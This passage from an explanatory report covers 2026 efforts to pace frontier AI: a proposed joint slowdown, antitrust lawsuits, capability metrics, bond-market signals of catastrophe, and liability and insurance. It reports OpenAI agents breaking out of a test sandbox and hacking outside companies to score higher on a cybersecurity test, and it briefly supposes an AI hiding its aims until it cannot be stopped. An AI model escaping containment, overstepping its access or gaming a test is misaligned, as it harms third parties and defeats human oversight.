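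This went beyond anything the policy required, and it contradicted Mowshowitz's conclusion from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. It also partly answers Couldry, who doubted that a company would hold back a model on the eve of a huge flotation. The answer is only partial because Anthropic held its model back eleven days after its flotation, when investors had already paid. The shares rose by about 7 per cent that morning, so investors did not punish the delay, though they may have expected other companies, which were also discussing a slowdown by then, to follow.

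Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Amodei rejects a complete halt because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's position at the front pushes rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful, and that the company could set a good example from second place.

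The remaining gap is clearest in Amodei's plan for AI that helps build its successors. He wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

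## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down together

Amodei wants the law to set a waiting period because a company that waits alone may lose its market position to a competitor that doesn't. In September 2026 he proposed that the leading American developers slow down together. Within a week the president had rejected the idea, and four paying customers had sued the companies for agreeing to it.

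### From an open letter to a plan

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training.

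A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of the most advanced AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) named Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google's head of AI safety among the first signatories. Five days later, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, put the number of signatories at 1,324. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies.

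The signatories wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition pressured each of them not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the OpenAI incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the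 internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they can check whether the company keeps its promises. He suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and immediately committed Anthropic to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Antitrust law might forbid some of the conversations needed for the second step, so he wanted the US government to mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

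### The replies

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk (who runs SpaceX's AI division) and Demis Hassabis (the chair of Google DeepMind) responded favourably the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

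President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on science and was his AI czar until March, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for antitrust law to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

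Sacks added that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". This could mean that the companies should agree with one another, which they feared was illegal, or that each should decide alone, which is lawful but hard to do in a competitive market. His case for liability, which the economist David Tan also recommends, is better. From 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat software as a product, so a developer can owe compensation for a defect even if it took reasonable care.

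Republican senator Josh Hawley also objected, saying there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. The companies nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which went considerably further than the narrow waiver Amodei had asked for. The Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

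The White House did accept something like Amodei's first step. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. Amodei later wrote that it recommended measures similar to his embedded evaluators. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and the companies had not agreed to slow down.

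### Why antitrust law distrusts a joint slowdown

Suppose two phone makers agree to release a new model every three years instead of every year. Both save money on research, and neither loses buyers to a newer phone from the other. Their customers pay the same and get older phones. A company that slowed down alone would not break the law, because its rival could still win those customers with a better phone.

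In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements of this kind. If competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually rule the agreement illegal without asking whether the competitors had good reasons. For less clear-cut agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

Companies have used joint restraint to delay safer products. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to hold back equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

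A public safety defence doesn't help much either. A society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, reasoning that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, because so many products can hurt people.

This creates a difficulty for AI. Antitrust law is one of the market institutions that defenders of capitalism value most, and it protects buyers well. A court can readily consider a subscriber who gets a weaker chatbot, but it has no obvious way to consider people who never bought one and would die in a catastrophe, even though the externality falls on them.

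The companies already have some legal options. They can lobby together for a law. They can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would sue, although its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs. If they register a joint research project, they face ordinary instead of triple damages, and courts must weigh the project's benefits. The government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives the members a defence against antitrust claims. It did this in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. But the government-sponsored agreement, which offers the most protection, needs the cooperation of an administration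 that has said no.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law. The hard part of writing any exemption is deciding which agreements it should cover. Sharing a method for catching deceptive models improves all the developers' products, and a court might well allow it today. An agreement not to train a stronger model before June needs an exemption far more because it restricts output, but that is also the kind of agreement a cartel would want.

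### Sued for slowing down and for not stopping

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they claim that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions worth less. Suing on behalf of subscribers across the country, they want triple damages and a court order to end the agreement.

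Stan explains that the plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails, treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They don't claim that the safety worries are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. They don't object to a company slowing down alone or to the companies asking Congress for regulation.

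The executives' praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, since none of them publicly named a speed or a date. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is stronger evidence, but the companies may have been comparing safety methods rather than planning a slowdown. The subscribers would also have to show how much they lost because no one built better models.

On 12 November, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta for the opposite reason, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

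Both groups of plaintiffs could win, because if a judge ordered all five companies to stop, they would be obeying a court, not making a deal with one another. The law lets a developer slow down alone or under compulsion, but makes it risky to do so by agreement. A developer that slows down alone may fall behind, as the race models suggest, so compulsion, which only a government can impose, is the most dependable of the three.

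### Safety measure or cartel

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes its own way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, also thinks the incumbents are seeking a cartel. Gomez and the companies asking for the exemption all have a commercial interest in the question.

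Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them, a power METR doesn't have.

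A slowdown could be profitable, so the companies' willingness to slow down does not settle the matter. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 66 per cent of its computing power to develop new capabilities. With pacing, this falls to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. Customers had at most 34 per cent before, so their share grows by at least half. The company could therefore sell more while spending less on research, provided its rivals did the same. In the simple race game between two companies, both were also better off if both waited. People who want an easier life would therefore sign the same agreement as people who sincerely fear a catastrophe.

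The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of the companies' motives. An agreement meant for safety would leave prices alone, put the heaviest burden on the leaders, let outsiders inspect the members, and end when the safeguards were ready. Amodei's first step looks sincere because Anthropic accepted it without waiting for a waiver or for its rivals. A broad exemption from antitrust law would look much worse. Antitrust law is an obstacle to only part of what he proposed. It may stop the companies from agreeing on a common speed, but each can still admit evaluators, publish safety methods or delay a model on its own.

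### How to measure a slowdown

No agreement or law can limit the pace of AI unless someone can measure it. In November Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of words in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) If every p is 1/4, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. This is the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely words, and it is called a perplexity of 4. If the loss falls to 1.10, the perplexity falls to 3.

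Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, with each promising not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. He also published OpenAI's loss figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. METR calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company and called loss a good candidate for setting limits. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, better information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, so publishing these figures without agreeing on limits could do harm.

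Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he has reservations about basing a limit on loss, because it covers only pretraining and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could stay under a limit on loss and put all its effort into that later stage.

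Counting the operations used in training would be worse. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 uses that number as its threshold for frontier models.

Dean and Larsen would instead limit how much of its computing power a company uses to improve capabilities. The company would log every job on its computers, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with what data. It would then classify each job, adjust for the power of the chips and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version. They think stricter auditing could reduce the error to as little as about 6 per cent.

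Someone also has to decide which jobs count as capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower rule that leaves room for safety research and serving customers. In doubtful cases they would count a job as capabilities work, because they think wrongly restricting harmless research matters less than missing research that speeds up AI.

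| What the rule limits | How a company could obey it and still speed up |
|---|---|
| Operations used to train a model | Find more efficient algorithms |
| Pretraining loss | Improve the model in later training |
| Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Buy more computers, or disguise research as something else |
| Scores on tests of ability | Improve skills the tests don't cover |

The third rule would need regular tightening. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of computing power used for capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent, so the company could do as much of that research as before once it owned 3.3 times as much computing power. Tests of ability are the most direct measure, but METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills most relevant to AI research are also getting harder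 to measure. A workable rule would probably have to combine several of these limits.

### China and open models

An agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors, and a little arithmetic shows how much that matters. Suppose the Americans are L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their former speed, while the Chinese companies continue as before. The Chinese catch up after T months, when

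T − L = sT, so T = L / (1 − s)

By then the Americans have made sT months' worth of progress in T months, so the slowdown has gained them T − sT months, which equals L. If they are six months ahead and go at half speed, their rivals catch up after a year, and the Americans have gained six months. If they stop completely, their rivals catch up after six months, and the Americans have again gained six months. However much they slow down, they can't gain more time than their lead without falling behind.

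This supports the main objection of Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far shorter. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Amodei, who wanted only an extra year or two, favours talks with China but also export controls, which could lengthen the American lead.

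The calculation assumes that Chinese companies advance at the same speed whatever American companies do. But some developers train their models on the answers of rivals' models, a practice called distillation. If the leading American models improved more slowly, these developers would have less to copy and might slow down too.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make an agreement harder to enforce. Their developers can't recall them, and users can keep improving them without joining any agreement. The best ones are Chinese, but American companies want to release them too. Several of the companies whose staff signed the employees' letter had publicly championed openness days before. Anthropic did not join them. According to Willison, Anthropic said it had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, but Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

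Trump met Xi Jinping in September, and the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Soon afterwards Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline could help after an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI. Nobody has set up a penalty, like the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, for staying out of an AI agreement.

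### Where things stood in early December

As of 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, put government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The Act would give the evaluators the legal force that Karpf found missing. It would also avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law don't need to agree with one another.

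The draft has only one Republican backer. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, in mid-2028 at the earliest. In September, Amodei warned of a possible disaster within 6 to 12 months.

The companies cooperated more easily on a narrower danger. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Both had found weaknesses in existing encryption methods and told the government about them. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop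 their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Neither company loses many customers by keeping such findings secret, and the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that competitors could generally share information about cyber threats. A joint limit on the speed of their main products would have neither advantage. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

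## Whether financial markets and insurers can put a price on catastrophe

AI companies have not agreed on a common limit to the pace of development, and Congress has not imposed one. Market economies handle most dangers by putting a price on them instead, but extinction is much harder to price. An insurer charges more to cover a wooden house than a brick one, and a bank charges more interest to a firm that may go bankrupt, which gives people a reason to be careful before any official gets involved.

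### Why nobody can collect on extinction

A contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out by 2050 is worthless, even to a buyer who thinks extinction is likely, because nobody would be left to spend the money. An insurance policy against extinction is worthless for the same reason. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could make claims, but their insurers would probably be bankrupt.

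Lawsuits have a similar limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. Take a company worth $10 billion that runs a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Limited liability adds to the problem by protecting shareholders' other property, though even without it courts could rarely collect enough to pay for a catastrophe. Andrew Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture describes the result as a tilt towards technologies with large private gains on average and underpriced costs in rare disasters.

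### The one price that should react

There is one price that should respond to the danger even though nobody can collect afterwards. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, would rise if investors expected AI to cause either extinction or explosive growth. People who expect to die have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be far richer soon. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest. In the simplest version,

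r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the hazard rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The curvature term from the growth models, γ, is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With impatience of 1 per cent, growth of 2 per cent and a curvature of 1, the interest rate is 3 per cent. A hazard of 5 per cent a year raises it to 8 per cent, because lenders want compensation for the chance that they won't be alive to be repaid. If AI instead raised growth to 30 per cent, the rate would be 31 per cent.

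An investor who expects fear of catastrophe to push up real interest rates can profit, and spend the money, before any catastrophe happens. A bond that pays $100 after inflation in 30 years costs about $41 when the real interest rate is 3 per cent and about $10 when it is 8 per cent. The investor can borrow such bonds, sell them at about $41 and buy them back at about $10 if the rate rises from 3 to 8 per cent.

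Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a blog post, when rates were low. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of minus 2.4 per cent in 2021, and the American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7 per cent in 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong. They estimated that if the market was wrong, investors could make $1 trillion from US government bonds alone.

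The evidence from real interest rates is better for growth than for extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to be followed by faster growth over the next decade. The periods overlap and the four economies tend to move together, so this amounts to only a few independent cases. In the 2023 paper, forecasters' surveys from 89 countries also link expected growth to real rates.

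For extinction, the evidence has to come from how individuals behave when they learn how long they are likely to live. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This shows that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but not that bond traders respond the same way to a danger that threatens everyone.

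### What interest rates show in 2026

Real rates have risen a great deal since then. In August 2026 the American 30-year real rate was about 3 per cent, close to an 18-year high (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). In September, Chinn (2026, *Is It Real?*) found that most of the rise in 10-year rates since February was in real rates, so fear of inflation is not the main explanation.

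If investors put the chance of extinction within 30 years at p, then under the formula this adds −ln(1 − p)/30 to the 30-year interest rate.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Percentage points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.4 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 78% (a hazard of 5% a year) | 5.0 |

An equally likely boom could add at most these same amounts. Even if it made people so rich that the bond's payout was worth nothing to them, the payout would be worth no less than it would be after extinction.

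In the survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent. Even if all of that risk fell within the next 30 years, it would add only 0.2 or 0.4 percentage points to the interest rate. The formula's error is larger than that, since it gives a rate of 3 per cent with no AI risk, while the actual rate averaged 0.7 per cent in 2022. Interest rates can therefore be evidence against the view that catastrophe is likely soon, but they are too imprecise a measure to distinguish a 5 per cent risk from no risk.

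Taken literally, the rise from 0.7 to 3 per cent would mean that investors now see about an even chance of extinction or an overwhelming boom within 30 years, but there are more ordinary explanations. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August to pay for AI, twice as much as in all of 2025. The US government was running a deficit of about 6 per cent of GDP, and central banks had stopped buying bonds. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, mainly blames government debt. If spending on AI had been keeping long-term rates up, they should have fallen when investors sold AI shares in early November. They hardly moved, although one week is a small sample.

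Studies of how bonds react to AI news mostly find the opposite of what the theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi report that a follow-up study by Björkegren also found that yields fell when companies released closed models, but rose when they released open-weight ones.

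In the simplest model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or lowered the growth they expected. It would be odd if faster progress in AI made investors less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi list other possible explanations, for example that AI will enrich people who save a large share of their income, or make government debt safer by raising tax revenue. Their data can't show which explanation is right, so nobody can yet infer the risk of extinction from bond prices.

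### Why investors may not price the danger

Bond prices reflect the beliefs of the people who trade bonds, and few of them may have thought about extinction. Those who have may find it expensive to bet against the rest. A trader who has borrowed and sold long-term bonds loses money each time rates fall, and may have to give up before others change their minds. If the others never do, the trader loses money whether or not the danger was real. But anyone who bet on higher rates at the end of 2022 has probably made money since, even if deficits caused the rise.

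Critics also doubt that people who expect a disaster would borrow and spend freely. Many would plan for the possibility that they survive and have to repay the loan.

Uncertainty can also push interest rates down, because people save more when they can't tell how well off they will be. This subtracts roughly γ²v/2 from the rate, where v is the variance of growth. Suppose the curvature γ is 2 and AI raises expected growth from 2 to 5 per cent, which adds 6 percentage points to the rate. If AI also makes growth so unpredictable that its standard deviation is 20 percentage points, this uncertainty subtracts 8 points, so the rate falls by 2 points overall. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent and the safe interest rate still falls almost to zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

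Even an accurate interest rate would do little to prevent a catastrophe. If the danger raised rates to 8 per cent, an AI company building a data centre would pay more to borrow, but so would a city building a hospital. The company would have a special reason to be careful only if someone charged it for the risk it creates.

### Who pays for a nuclear accident

American law has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since the 1950s, when many people thought companies would not build reactors unless their liability for accidents was limited. Congress limited it in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the system now works for a large reactor.

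| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| The first $500 million | Private insurers of the site |
| The next $15.8 billion or so | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $166 million for each reactor |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides should pay |

The first layer is ordinary insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. At that price, insurers would break even if they paid one full claim for about every 450 years of a site's operation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money to live on and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has yet required money from the second layer.

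The second layer gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. After Three Mile Island, the owners set up an institute to inspect one another's reactors, and the industry's mutual insurer uses the institute's ratings. AI developers have no such arrangement. In the race models, a developer gains mainly from getting ahead, but if it had to help pay for a rival's accident, it would gain from sharing a good safeguard.

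Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. Japanese law had no cap, but the government still had to help pay because the company couldn't.

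Public ownership doesn't remove the problem. The US government owns nuclear weapons plants and hires contractors to run them. The law lets the government cover everything the contractors owe after an accident, so taxpayers would pay. The government can fine contractors for breaking safety rules and prosecute their staff, but officials can impose the same penalties on private reactor owners.

### Damages for near misses

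The American law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore make developers pay for part of that harm earlier, when a smaller accident shows that they risked such a disaster.

Suppose a certain kind of failure usually does $100 million of damage, but one time in a thousand it does $10 trillion. A developer could pay for the usual accident but not for the catastrophe. Weil's method would add $10 billion, a thousandth of $10 trillion, to the damages for each usual accident. This extra amount is called punitive damages because it goes beyond compensating the victim. It would give the developer a reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though the developer couldn't pay for it afterwards.

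The July hack of Hugging Face and Modal Labs by OpenAI agents might qualify as a near miss. Today, Hugging Face might recover its cleanup costs if it sued and proved that OpenAI had been negligent. Under Weil's proposal, it would not have to prove negligence, and the court would also consider how likely the same kind of failure was to cause far greater harm.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, lists the two changes American law would need. The first is strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. The second is much wider use of punitive damages, which courts now mostly reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. The punitive damages in the example are a hundred times the victim's compensation, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely be ten or more times that amount.

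The framework Weil presented at Harvard in February 2026 also requires developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. This would make more money available to pay damages, and an insurer with its own money at stake might inspect a developer more strictly than an official would.

But somebody still has to estimate the chance that a small failure could have become a catastrophe, and no court could say which estimate was right. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion. If a court thought a failure had one chance in a million of killing everyone, the punitive damages would be $80 billion, about what Anthropic raised when it sold shares in November. If it thought the chance was one in a hundred thousand, they would be $800 billion, which hardly any company could pay.

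Weil acknowledges other gaps in liability. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, he writes that a leading lab's progress can push its rivals to be less careful, but that courts can't sensibly make the leading lab pay for harm its rivals cause. Liability also works badly when a danger is unlikely to produce smaller accidents first. If an AI system hid its aims until it could no longer be stopped, courts would have no earlier harm to punish.

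Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The inquiry found that BP had taken its declining rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe, although falls and cuts have different causes from explosions. Weil therefore wants damages to be heaviest where the precautions that prevent a small accident would also prevent the catastrophe.

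### What insurers and lawmakers have done so far

Insurers sell some cover for AI, mostly for ordinary mistakes. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies that cover losses caused by faulty chatbots, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though some of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the private insurance on a single nuclear site.

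Other insurers have been trying to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A fault in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day, which would be harder for insurers to absorb than one customer's large loss.

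Insurers who withdraw from covering AI warn others about its risks, but they don't stop anyone from selling it. American nuclear operators must have insurance to run a large reactor, whereas an AI developer that can't get insurance can usually operate without it. If the law required AI developers to have insurance, insurers' refusal to cover them would have much the same effect as a ban.

The laws in force in 2026 only partly make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Since January, California's AB 316 has prevented companies that develop or use AI from arguing in court that the AI acted autonomously, but a victim still has to prove the rest of the case. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer breaks its transparency and safety rules, but these fines don't compensate victims.

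The European Union's new product liability rules will cover injury, damaged property and lost data. But in most cases a developer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may apply to the failures that worry AI researchers most. The EU also dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for AI. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties. A 2025 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. That same year, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits over AI that professionals such as doctors use, if the developers published enough information about it.

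### Whether the state has to take over

The Australian climate researcher David Spratt (2021), in *What roles for markets and for the state*, argues that markets can't price an existential risk efficiently because the damage is "beyond calculation". In the full essay, which Resilience republished, he says that nobody can attach meaningful probabilities to dangers such as wars and collapsing states in a hotter world. He wants governments to take charge of the climate as they do when a bushfire threatens a town, without inviting bids from companies. Spratt (2023), in *Why markets fail on fossil fuel pollution*, adds that policymakers have relied on markets for more than 30 years and that this has failed.

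Governments have kept most carbon prices far below the estimated damage from emissions, so the results so far are evidence of weak policy at least as much as of what a high price could do. Governments also can't calculate the chance of extinction any better than insurers can. If the possible damage is infinite, any policy that might slightly reduce the risk is worth any cost, so comparing costs and benefits can't help officials choose between two such policies.

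Spratt is right, however, that a government can act without putting a price on the risk. It can forbid every company in the country from doing something dangerous until someone shows that it is safe, as regulators do with new drugs. He points to Australia's strict early response to Covid, which kept transmission close to zero at the time. But his examples come from governments that were willing to act, and a state that wants advanced AI for its army may be as reluctant to stop as any company.

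Liability is most useful for dangers that give some warning. A developer that expected a $10 billion bill after an incident like the one in July would test its agents' restraints more carefully, without officials having to decide which tests to run. But Congress or the courts would first have to change the law, and the courts are slow. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. A government would have to set the conditions in advance for building any system whose first serious failure could also be the last.

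## Inequality if machines can do all the work

Liability and insurance deal with accidents, but AI could also harm people while working as its makers intended, if machines did all the work and the income went to their owners. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell, the economist behind one of the growth models discussed earlier, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history, expect roughly this outcome.

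The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so inequality keeps growing until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. In their essay, Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

### Why more capital has raised wages

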